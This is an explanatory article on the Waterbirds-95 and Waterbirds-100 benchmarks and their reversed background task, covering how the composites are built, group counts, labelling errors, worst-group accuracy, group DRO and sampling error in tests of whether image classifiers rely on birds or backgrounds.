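# Waterbirds-100 and its reversed version: testing whether image classifiers use the bird or the background

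## What the test asks, and the ideas needed to follow it

Waterbirds-100 is a set of composite photographs used to test which part of a picture an image classifier relies on. Each picture combines a bird cut out of one photograph with scenery from another. In the training pictures, waterbirds such as gulls and puffins always appear in front of water, and landbirds always appear in front of land.

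Suppose a test picture shows a puffin pasted onto a bamboo forest, and the classifier must label it "waterbird" or "landbird". A classifier that uses the beak and plumage will answer "waterbird", while one that uses the bamboo will answer "landbird". Both methods give the same answer on every training picture, so only a picture like this one can show which the classifier uses. The bird and background are mismatched in half of the test pictures.

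"Waterbird" is the right answer only because the test's designers chose to ask about the bird. The reversed version of Waterbirds-100 uses the same photographs, but the question is whether the scene is land or water. The bamboo then determines the right answer, and the puffin is the distraction.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes in pixel values and returns a score for each possible label. During training, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and the training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. With training pictures $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the aim is to find

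$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\ell$ for the loss on a single picture. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the paper that introduced the original Waterbirds dataset, treat it as the standard procedure and measure their own method against it. "Plain training" is a shorter name for the same thing: minimising the average loss, with no correction for misleading cues.

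The formula has no term for birds or scenery. Let $b(x)$ be the type of bird in picture $x$ and $s(x)$ the type of scenery, each coded 0 for land and 1 for water. In the Waterbirds-100 training set, $b(x_i)=s(x_i)$ for every $i$. A classifier that computes $b$, one that computes $s$, and one that uses a bit of both therefore give identical outputs on every training picture and have identical loss. A training error of zero doesn't show what the network uses to predict the label.

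Testing a classifier on new pictures from the same source does not reveal whether it relies on the background, since bird and scenery will match there too. Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, an honors thesis at Brown University, calls this sort of reliance "largely invisible" under ordinary evaluation. It shows up when the test pictures break the pattern. The usual way of building classifiers does not discourage this reliance either. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that a model trained and scored in the standard way can gain from any correlation between images and labels, as long as the correlation also holds in the test set.

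### Spurious cues, groups and conflict images

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in training but is not relevant to the intended task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines this more formally. A task maps input features to target features, and only some of the inputs are relevant to solving it as intended. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that relevant set is spurious. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation.

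On this definition, whether a cue is spurious depends on what the classification is meant to follow. In the survey's running example of landbirds and waterbirds, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious if someone wanted to classify by habitat. Ornithologists also count habitat among the main cues for identifying a bird.

The definition also doesn't specify how strong the correlation must be. Sagawa and colleagues describe spurious correlations as "misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold". That description fits their original dataset, in which 5% of the birds of each class appear on the wrong background. In Waterbirds-100, the heuristic works for every training example and first fails at test time. The survey explicitly allows a spurious correlation to have a coefficient of one, so its definition covers both datasets.

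Waterbirds spend more time near water, so bird type and background are somewhat correlated in the real world. Waterbirds-100 deliberately makes that correlation perfect as a stress test, and researchers still build tests like it. For example, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) assembles training sets of similar-looking animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie-chickens, in which each animal appears against only one kind of background. Its test set includes the reversed pairings.

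Two types of bird and two types of background make four combinations. Each combination is a group:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | aligned image | conflict image |
| **Waterbird** | conflict image | aligned image |

In an aligned image the bird and the background match, as they do throughout the Waterbirds-100 training set. In a conflict image they don't. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) makes the same division relative to the training set, calling aligned images in-distribution and conflict images out-of-distribution. Researchers measure accuracy on each of the four groups separately and usually give most weight to the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy. The puffin in the bamboo stays in the same group whether the task is to classify the bird or the background, but the correct answer changes.

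### Two questions and their many names

The conventional bird task is to classify the bird as a landbird or a waterbird, while the reversed background task is to classify the background as land or water. Two papers from 2022 used the background task. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) kept the Waterbirds-100 training set unchanged and relabelled the validation and test pictures by background, to test whether a phrase such as "a photo of a landscape" could steer a classifier towards one task or the other. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) used the task to study what features a network learns when a misleading cue is present. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) ran both tasks side by side in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*.

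These papers do not share a vocabulary:

| Term | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95 | In training, 95% of the birds of each class appear on the matching background | Waterbirds (Sagawa and colleagues); Waterbirds-95% (Petryk and colleagues); Waterbirds95 (Yang) |
| Waterbirds-100 | In training, every bird appears on the matching background | Waterbirds-100% (Petryk and colleagues); Waterbirds100 (Yang); Waterbird-100 |
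| Bird task | Landbird or waterbird? | Conventional setting (Rao and colleagues) |
| Background task | Land or water? | Reversed setting (Rao and colleagues); inverted or reverse Waterbirds (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*); Waterbirds-100 Backgrounds; Waterbirds-100-reverse |

"Waterbirds" with no number nearly always means Waterbirds-95. "Inverted Waterbirds" is more ambiguous, because it specifies the test but not the training set. *Last Layer Re-Training*, for example, also runs the inverted test on networks trained on the 95% data.

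### The networks and the heat maps

Most experiments on these pictures use a ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network with fifty layers. A convolutional layer slides many small filters over its input and records, for each filter, a grid showing how strongly it responded at each location. Later layers work on the grids from earlier ones, so their filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns. At the end, the network averages each of the last grids into a single number and computes each label's score as a weighted sum of those numbers.

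The ResNet-50 in these experiments is almost always pretrained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs sorted into categories. Researchers replace its final layer with a new one that has two outputs, then continue training on the bird composites. ImageNet includes many kinds of bird and a great deal of outdoor scenery, so the network probably has filters useful for detecting either the bird or the background before it is trained on the composites. Its behaviour on Waterbirds-100 therefore reflects its ImageNet training as well as the composites.

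The other model that comes up often is CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions collected from the web. It has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and caption belong together and less similar when they do not. CLIP can then classify images without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A user writes a short description for each label, and the prediction is the label whose description has the list closest to the image's.

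However, CLIP's own classifications of birds and backgrounds can be biased. Petryk and colleagues note that "landbird" and "waterbird" are uncommon on the web, so CLIP may have had few examples to learn them from. Ye, Wang and colleagues warn in *SAGE* that CLIP may identify an object from the backgrounds it often appears with, which is the failure Waterbirds tests for.

An attribution map is a heat map that estimates how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. One of the simplest kinds, the class activation map, follows directly from the structure of a ResNet. If $F_d(u,v)$ is the response of the $d$-th filter at location $(u,v)$ in the last convolutional layer, and $W_{c,d}$ is the weight that the final layer gives to that filter for label $c$, then the map for label $c$ is

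$$A_c(u,v) = \sum_d W_{c,d}\,F_d(u,v).$$

High values mark the places that raised the score for $c$. Grad-CAM, a widely used related method, takes its weights from gradients (how much the score would change if a filter's response changed slightly), so it works on networks with other kinds of final layer. These maps are coarse. For example, the Grad-CAM maps that Petryk and colleagues draw from CLIP are seven-by-seven grids, which they stretch to cover a picture 224 pixels wide.

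Waterbirds suits attribution maps because its two cues, the bird and the background, occupy separate pixels. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) can therefore define the background cue as everything outside the bird's outline. A map that highlights the bamboo is some evidence that the network relied on the background. That evidence is limited because attribution methods are often unfaithful to the model they are meant to explain, as Rao and colleagues warn. Part of their work uses B-cos networks, which are designed so that the maps follow from the network's computation. Even an accurate map shows only location, so a highlighted patch on a puffin does not reveal whether the network responded to the beak or to the colour of the breast.

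Many attribution maps are also differentiable, so training can adjust the network's parameters to change the map. This allows one form of guidance, which is extra information given during training about which part of the image should decide the answer. The researcher marks that part and adds a penalty to the loss when the map highlights areas outside it.

### Background reliance before Waterbirds-100

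Researchers suspected that image classifiers use backgrounds long before these datasets existed. Xiao and colleagues cite work on this going back to 2007. Their own study, published in 2020 between the original Waterbirds and Waterbirds-100, measured the effect in the networks of that time.

ImageNet-9 is a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. In altered copies of these photographs, the foreground object is removed, the background is blacked out, or the object is moved onto a background from another picture. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached roughly 40–50% accuracy on the ordinary test photographs, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine classes.

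That result shows that backgrounds carry usable information. To test whether a network uses it when the object is also visible, Xiao and colleagues compared two sets of composites. In one, each object sits on a background from another picture of its own class, and in the other, the background comes from a randomly chosen class. Both sets involve cutting and pasting, so any damage from the editing should affect them about equally, and the difference in accuracy estimates how much the network depends on a matching background. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 82.3% on the first set and 76.3% on the second, a gap of 6 points. The same architecture trained only on images from the nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet-trained networks relied less on backgrounds. A preliminary test did not support either finer categories or more training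 images as the reason.

Averages like these don't show how badly some backgrounds can mislead a classifier. For 87.5% of the foreground objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. Relying on backgrounds also helped with ordinary pictures. The classifier got about 35% of the ordinary test pictures right as they were but wrong once the object was placed on a random background.

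How much a network relies on the background depends heavily on its training data. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on composites with random backgrounds and another on ordinary photographs. The first was 17.3 points more accurate on such composites. When shown only backgrounds, it was right 15% of the time, which is close to guessing. It was also less accurate than the second network on ordinary photographs, where the background often helps identify the subject.

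In all of these experiments, the correct answer was the class of the foreground object, even for networks trained on backgrounds with the animal or vehicle removed. No network had to classify the scenery while an object stood in front of it, so the study could measure how much backgrounds mislead an object classifier, but not how much objects mislead a background classifier.

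## How the pictures are made, and how the versions differ

All versions of Waterbirds are made with the procedure that Sagawa and colleagues wrote for Waterbirds-95. The procedure defines which birds count as waterbirds and which backgrounds count as land. It also introduced some errors into the pictures, and these errors still change scores by several points.

### Putting a bird into a scene

The birds come from CUB-200-2011 (short for Caltech-UCSD Birds), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph comes with the species name and a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues sorted the species into waterbirds and landbirds. The waterbirds are seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific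 loon). Every other species is a landbird. The label depends only on the species, so a kingfisher photographed over a stream is still a landbird.

The backgrounds come from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. The water backgrounds are from the categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and the land backgrounds are from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest". Because every land background is a forest, a network can usually tell the two kinds of background apart by distinguishing trees from open water.

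The mask then joins the two photographs. Let $m(u,v)$ be 1 where the pixel at position $(u,v)$ belongs to the bird and 0 elsewhere. In essence, the finished picture is

$$x(u,v) = m(u,v)\,x_{\text{bird}}(u,v) + \bigl(1-m(u,v)\bigr)\,x_{\text{scene}}(u,v).$$

Aligned and conflict images both have their original backgrounds replaced. For example, when a gull photographed against the sea is placed in front of water, it is a different body of water. Because every picture in the dataset is edited, signs of editing do not reveal whether a picture is aligned.

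The masks remain useful after the pictures are made, because they mark where the bird is in every picture for anyone who wants to give a classifier that information. Locating the birds without them takes work. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) proposes a training method that doesn't use the masks. For that paper, an annotator marked the birds in 287 pictures by hand, patch by patch, which took a little over four hours, or just under a minute per picture.

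Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official split between training and test photographs, so no bird photograph in the test set appears in training, on any background. They moved a random 20% of the training photographs into a validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate but not to adjust the network's parameters.

The 95% pairing applies only to the training set. The validation and test sets split each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, which puts 642 waterbirds on land in the test set. With the training set's proportions there would be about 64, too few for a reliable accuracy figure. Sagawa and colleagues could do this only because they were making the pictures themselves. They had no way to produce more examples of the rare groups for their other two datasets, which contain celebrity faces and pairs of sentences.

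They also point out that a balanced validation set is not usually available. People normally set aside part of their training data for validation, and that part has the same skew as the rest. Choosing settings for the worst group would then probably be harder and noisier.

Later work on Waterbirds-95 has often kept these splits. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which presents a method for raising worst-group accuracy without group labels on the training pictures, uses the same training, validation and test sets. Results on Waterbirds-95 therefore often come from the same pictures and can be compared directly, which is less true of results on Waterbirds-100.

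### The group counts

| Set | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95, training | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 4,795 |
| Waterbirds-100, training (pictures generated afresh) | 3,694 | 0 | 0 | 1,101 | 4,795 |
| Waterbirds-100, training (conflict images removed) | 3,498 | 0 | 0 | 1,057 | 4,555 |
| Validation, balanced | 467 | 466 | 133 | 133 | 1,199 |
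| Test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 | 5,794 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, gives the four Waterbirds-95 training counts correctly but lists the groups in the opposite order, which would put 3,498 waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land, so the order in the table above is correct.

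Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in every row, because most CUB species are landbirds. This imbalance complicates the study of backgrounds, because a network can lower its training loss a little by favouring "landbird" whatever the picture shows. A network that always answered "landbird" would be right on 78% of the test pictures.

The imbalance also affects the two tasks differently. On the bird task, the share of landbirds is about the same in training and testing. On the background task, 77% of the Waterbirds-100 training pictures are labelled "land", but only half of the test pictures are. Favouring the more common label therefore helps average accuracy on the bird task but not on the background task. On both tasks, it should reduce accuracy most on conflict images whose correct label is the rarer one, which are waterbirds on land for the bird task and landbirds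 on water for the background task.

Still, the class imbalance seems to explain little of the poor performance on Waterbirds-100. Petryk and colleagues trained networks with and without extra weight on the rarer class. Worst-group accuracy on the bird task was 34.8% with the extra weight and 34.3% without it, while repeated runs of either method varied by about 7 points.

### Two training sets called Waterbirds-100

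The table has two rows for Waterbirds-100 because researchers have made it in two ways. Petryk and colleagues reran Sagawa and colleagues' code with the pairing set to 100%. The code picks a background at random from the right categories for each bird, so rerunning it produced new pictures throughout, including in the validation and test sets. The training set still had 4,795 pictures.

Kirichenko and colleagues built a 95% set with the same code, then removed the 240 conflict images from its training set. This left 4,555 training images and did not change the test images.

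Removing the conflict images from the 95% training set to make a 100% version changes nothing else, except that the set becomes 5% smaller. Generating all the pictures afresh keeps the size constant but also changes the backgrounds in the test set, which measurably affects accuracy. CLIP, classifying zero-shot and so without any training on the composites, had a worst-group accuracy of 43.5% on the Waterbirds-95 test pictures and 46.7% on the new ones. A difference of a few points between a Waterbirds-95 score and a Waterbirds-100 score can therefore come from the random choice of backgrounds. The drop for plain training, from 73.1% to 34.3% in Petryk and colleagues' experiments, is much too large to be explained this way.

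The regenerated training set has 12 more landbirds and 12 fewer waterbirds than Waterbirds-95. Changing the backgrounds would not alter these counts. Choosing new validation birds at random could, but it should also have shifted the validation counts by 12, and the published validation counts are identical. The two training sets therefore seem to differ slightly in their birds as well as their backgrounds, though 12 birds are unlikely to affect any score noticeably.

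On the bird task, plain training gives similar results on both versions of Waterbirds-100. Kirichenko and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%, about 4 points above Petryk and colleagues' figure, a difference well within the variation between runs. On the background task, the two papers report very different figures, 36.1% and 72.9%. The 240 missing pictures are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The training settings differ much more. Kirichenko and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the pictures during training, which Petryk and colleagues did not, and they used a penalty on large parameters a thousand times stronger. A score on "Waterbirds-100" is hard to interpret unless you know which version the researchers used and how they trained on it.

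When Kirichenko and colleagues generated the composites, they also saved every bird on a plain grey background and every scene with no bird in it. With these two sets they could test a network on one cue at a time, using the same birds and scenes that appear in the composites. They also made a 50% training set by replacing the backgrounds of as few randomly chosen pictures as possible, roughly 2,160 by the counts above.

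### Validation sets with and without conflict images

The validation set in Petryk and colleagues' version of Waterbirds-100 is balanced, like the original's. Half of its 1,199 pictures are conflict images, even though the training set has none. In the version that Rao and colleagues use, conflict images appear only in the test set.

This matters because validation pictures can show which task is meant when the training pictures cannot. A researcher choosing between two training runs can use a balanced validation set to see which one produced a classifier that uses the bird. With Rao and colleagues' set, both runs may look equally good until the final test.

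A balanced validation set can also influence a result indirectly. For the bird task on Waterbirds-100, Petryk and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen on Waterbirds-95, where the validation set was also balanced and the training set included 240 conflict images.

### What changes when the task is reversed

The correct label for a picture is $b(x)$, the type of bird (0 for land, 1 for water), in the bird task and $s(x)$, the type of scenery, in the background task. Reversing the task replaces $b(x)$ with $s(x)$, so a picture's label changes only if it is a conflict image, where $b(x)\neq s(x)$.

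The Waterbirds-100 training set has no conflict images, so the training labels are the same numbers in both versions. Only their meaning changes, with 0 standing for "landbird" in the original version and "land" in the reversed one. Plain training uses only the pixels and the numbers, so a researcher can train one network and score it against either version's answers.

Reversing the task leaves the training labels unchanged. In Petryk and colleagues' version, it changes the labels of 599 of the 1,199 validation pictures and 2,897 of the 5,794 test pictures, about half of each set. In Rao and colleagues' version, it changes only the test labels. For methods that use guidance, the guidance must also change from pointing at the bird to pointing at the background.

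Reversing Waterbirds-95 is a bigger change because it alters 240 training labels. The 184 landbirds on water go from 0 to 1, and the 56 waterbirds on land go from 1 to 0. Networks trained for the bird and background tasks therefore learn from different labels, which may partly explain a difference between their scores.

The reversed Waterbirds-95 is also not a mirror image of the original. On the bird task, the misleading cue agrees with the label equally often in both classes:

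| | Pictures labelled 0 (land) | Pictures labelled 1 (water) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird task: background agrees with the label | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Background task: bird agrees with the label | 98.4% | 85.2% |

The second row is uneven because landbirds are much more common than waterbirds. Of the 3,554 training pictures with a land background, only 56 contain a waterbird, while 184 of the 1,241 with a water background contain a landbird. A network learning the background task from this set therefore has many counterexamples among the water scenes and very few among the land scenes. In Waterbirds-100 all four percentages are 100, so this asymmetry disappears.

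Kirichenko and colleagues ran the reversed task on their 50%, 95% and 100% sets and wrote that earlier work had not considered it. Petryk and colleagues' version, which used only the 100% set, appeared in the same year.

### Birds with the wrong label

Some of the pictures are mislabelled. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a method that hides the image regions a network relies on most and then trains it a little further, reported two faults in Waterbirds-95. One was that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird", which the paper attributed to similar species names. The researchers corrected these labels and released the result, usually known as corrected Waterbirds.

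Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) put the number of affected species at three in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. These seem to be the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee. All three live on land, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) list them as water birds in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, which uses a separate test built from CUB photographs. The tern is on the list of waterbirds, and "Eastern" and "Western" both contain "tern", so a program that searched the species names for that word and ignored capital letters would make exactly these three mistakes.

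The three mislabeled species, out of 200 in total, all fall into the smaller class, so the errors affect a larger share of it. The test set has about 29 pictures per species, so roughly 87 test pictures have the wrong label, about half of them on land backgrounds. The ones on land make up close to 7% of the 642 "waterbirds on land", usually the group with the lowest accuracy. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on this group. A network can score higher only by learning the labeling mistakes, which is possible because the training labels contain them too.

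Jo and colleagues came across the problem while testing five methods on a harder version of Waterbirds-95 they had made, in which the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. Accuracy should have fallen, and it did for three of the methods. But it rose for group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' technique of minimising the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, and for Jo and colleagues' own extension of it.

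| Worst-group accuracy | Original labels | Harder version | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8% | 93.7% | 95.1% |

With corrected labels, the ordinary version is easier than the harder one, as expected. The order was probably reversed before because towhees, meadowlarks and pewees are neither waterfowl nor seabirds, so the harder version left them out of the waterbirds on land. The wrong labels therefore lowered these two methods' scores by about 4 points. Published methods for Waterbirds-95 often differ by less than that. In Jo and colleagues' comparison on the original labels, four methods, including their own, score between 90.2% and 90.8%.

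Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give a much larger figure for plain training, reporting a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% on the corrected data, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues found on the original. Most of that gap may come from differences in training settings rather than the corrected labels. Other researchers' plain training on uncorrected data has reached 73.1% and 73.8%, so settings alone can change the result by more than 13 points. Two runs with identical settings, one on each version, would show the correction's effect on plain training more clearly. On the corrected data, group DRO reached 89.3% and MaskTune 86.4%, so plain training is still well behind, but by less than the older numbers suggest.

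The corrected release is a version of Waterbirds-95. The errors seem to have carried over into Petryk and colleagues' Waterbirds-100, since its published test set has 1,284 waterbirds, the same number as the original, and correcting three species would have removed about 87 of them. If so, the pairing of birds and backgrounds in its training set is not quite perfect, despite the name. Around 70 of the 4,795 training pictures show a landbird in front of water with the label 1 (waterbird), which matches the background but not the bird.

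These pictures are probably too few to make a network rely on the background, especially as it can learn to class towhees with gulls. The errors make some of the labels for the bird task wrong. The labels for the background task are all still correct, because the code that made each picture also chose its scene. The only effect there is that some pictures are counted in the wrong group.

### Stray birds and cut edges

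Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also found that some of the Places photographs used as backgrounds already have birds in them. When the code pastes a landbird onto a lake with ducks on it, the finished picture contains both kinds of bird but is labelled only "landbird". The team looked for such pictures by hand and removed them. Stray birds are less of a problem when the task is to classify the background, because a lake with ducks on it is still a water scene.

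Cutting out and pasting the birds may introduce clues to the type of bird that are not features of the bird itself. A mask that is slightly too large keeps a thin rim of the original photograph, so a gull might be pasted onto bamboo with some sea or sky around it. A duck photographed while swimming has no visible legs or underside, so its cutout ends in a flat line where the water was. Because these clues would stay with the bird on any background, they would help a classifier on the bird task and interfere with the background task. Accuracy scores cannot show whether a network recognises a mallard by its head or by its flat lower edge.

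Wang and colleagues avoided pasting altogether. Their test set, Waterbird-Edit, consists of unaltered CUB photographs, and they used a vision-language model to label each background as land or water. The birds sit naturally in their surroundings, with no cut edges. This method gives less control over the groups, and the 500 photographs they selected are unevenly spread across the four combinations of bird and background. The background labels are also only as reliable as the model that assigned them.

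## Worst-group accuracy and what it hides

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it handles worst. Let $T_{b,s}$ be the test pictures with bird type $b$ and scenery $s$, let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer for picture $x$, and let $y(x)$ be the correct label. Then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{b,s} = \frac{1}{|T_{b,s}|}\sum_{x\in T_{b,s}} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y(x)], \qquad \mathrm{WGA} = \min_{b,s}\,\mathrm{Acc}_{b,s}.$$

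The same formula applies to both tasks, with $y(x)=b(x)$ for the bird task and $y(x)=s(x)$ for the background task. The worst group can differ between networks, although some papers fix one group in advance and report the accuracy on that group.

Two hypothetical classifiers illustrate what worst-group accuracy adds on the bird task. One uses only the background, while the other uses only the bird and classifies 90% of birds correctly, with its errors spread evenly across the groups.

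| | Waterbirds-95 training set | Test set | Worst test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 95.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Uses only the bird | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The background classifier is right on every aligned image and wrong on every conflict image. It therefore correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and 2,897 of the 5,794 test images (50%). Anyone choosing between the two classifiers on data that resembles the training set would pick the background classifier, because it scores 5 points higher. On the Waterbirds-100 training set, where every image is aligned, it would score 100%.

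### Three kinds of average

Papers usually report average accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy, but they don't all compute the average the same way. A hypothetical network might score 99% on landbirds on land, 80% on landbirds on water, 60% on waterbirds on land and 95% on waterbirds on water.

| Average | Result |
|---|---|
| Every test picture counts equally | 86.8% |
| Every group counts equally | 83.5% |
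| Groups weighted by their share of the Waterbirds-95 training set | 96.9% |

Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training set. They had artificially balanced the test set, and the weighted average gives the accuracy a user would see if new pictures resembled the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a network can misclassify all of them and lose about one percentage point of average accuracy.

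On Waterbirds-100, the third kind of average would give conflict images no weight. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 74.8% for plain training there, which is far too low for an average over aligned images alone, so it probably counts every test image equally. Its average for plain training on Waterbirds-95 is 90.7%, against 97.3% in Sagawa and colleagues' work, and most of that difference probably comes from how the averages are calculated.

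### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues wanted a measure for models that do well on average and still fail consistently on rare kinds of example. Their examples include models that rely on spurious correlations and models that serve some groups of people badly. They also had a more formal reason. Suppose the proportions of the four groups in future data are unknown, and write them as $q_g\ge 0$ with $\sum_g q_g=1$. Accuracy on such data is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so

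$$\sum_g q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g \;\ge\; \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g.$$

Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the groups. This assumes that only the proportions of the groups change, not the kind of pictures within each group.

Group DRO (short for group distributionally robust optimisation) turns the same idea into a training method. Plain training minimises the average loss, while group DRO minimises the largest of the average losses within each group:

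$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$. The procedure keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training picture from it.
2. Compute the network's loss on that picture.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
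4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss, with a step size proportional to the group's weight.

The procedure gives more weight to groups on which the network keeps doing badly, so those groups have more influence on the parameters. It works on batches of pictures and takes less than 5% longer than plain training. It requires group labels for all the training pictures, but not for the test pictures.

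Group DRO at first worked much less well than its objective suggests. A large network can fit every training picture, including all 56 waterbirds on land, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves no worst group to improve. The method became much more effective once Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training set perfectly, either with a heavy penalty on large parameters or by stopping after a single pass through the data.

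| Waterbirds-95, test accuracy (2019) | Plain training: average | Plain training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Heavy parameter penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best settings found in a search | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

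After one pass of plain training, the network reaches 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% worst-group accuracy, close to the hypothetical classifier that uses only the background. A network that cannot fit every image misclassifies those whose errors raise the average loss least, which in Waterbirds-95 are the conflict images.

The last row also includes a correction for group size. With the heavy penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, but only 1.0 point lower on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which gives small groups more weight in training. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With the heavy penalty, the correction alone raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

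A simpler method, drawing training pictures from the four groups equally often with no changing weights, did nearly as well, reaching 88.0% in the same search.

Group DRO's average accuracy in the table is 3.5 points lower than plain training's, but this difference depends on how the average is calculated. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their proportions in the training set, which favours a network that relies on the background. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, group DRO had a higher average on Waterbirds-95 than plain training, 93.2% against 90.7%.

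Group DRO trains a classifier to minimize its highest loss across groups. Two of the four groups in Waterbirds-100 have no training pictures, so training uses only the losses for landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 56.5% for group DRO on Waterbirds-100, compared with 87.2% on Waterbirds-95.

### Where Waterbirds-95 stands now

The best scores have risen only slightly since 2019. To, Wilson and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025). They train a network in the usual way, freeze everything except the last layer, and replace that layer with fifteen small classifiers. Each classifier stores a typical example of each class as a point in the network's feature space, and gives a picture the label of the nearer point. An extra term in the loss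 pushes the classifiers apart so that they don't all rely on the same features.

The method scores 94.1% both with and without group labels, but this may be due as much to the validation set as to the method's ability to find the groups unaided. The small classifiers learn from the validation set, where half of each class appears on each background. A sample from that set with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds is therefore balanced across all four groups, on average, even without group labels.

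Worst-group accuracy also has little room left to show real improvement. Because of the three mislabelled species, differences between methods above about 93% partly measure how well each method has learned the wrong labels.

The plain-training baseline also varies between studies. To and colleagues list 69.1% for the baseline in an earlier benchmark and 77.9% for their own, which trained for longer and used stronger random cropping and flipping. That is a gain of almost 9 points with no correction for spurious cues, so a paper can make its method look better by choosing a weak baseline.

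### Sampling error

The smallest test groups have 642 pictures each. If a network's true accuracy on such a group is $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{642}},$$

which comes to 1.9 points at 40% and 1.2 points at 90%. A measured 40% is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from about 36% to 44%. The landbird groups, with 2,255 pictures each, have roughly half as much error.

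Many papers instead report the spread over repeated training runs, which doesn't include the error from the choice of test pictures. Every run is tested on the same 642 pictures, so averaging over more runs doesn't reduce that error. On Waterbirds-100, the variation between runs is usually the larger problem. Liu and colleagues' plain training had a worst-group accuracy of 46.4% there, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, compared with 1.5 points on Waterbirds-95.

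Taking the minimum across groups biases worst-group accuracy slightly downward. When several groups have nearly the same true accuracy, the lowest measured accuracy tends to come from a group that scored below its true accuracy by chance. The invented bird classifier, whose true accuracy is 90% on every group, would usually score slightly below 90% on its worst group.

Worst-group accuracy is even noisier on the validation set, where each waterbird group has only 133 pictures. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 2.6 points. Researchers commonly use this measure to choose settings, so they may easily pass over the best ones for others that happened to suit those 133 pictures.

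### Low scores without a misleading background

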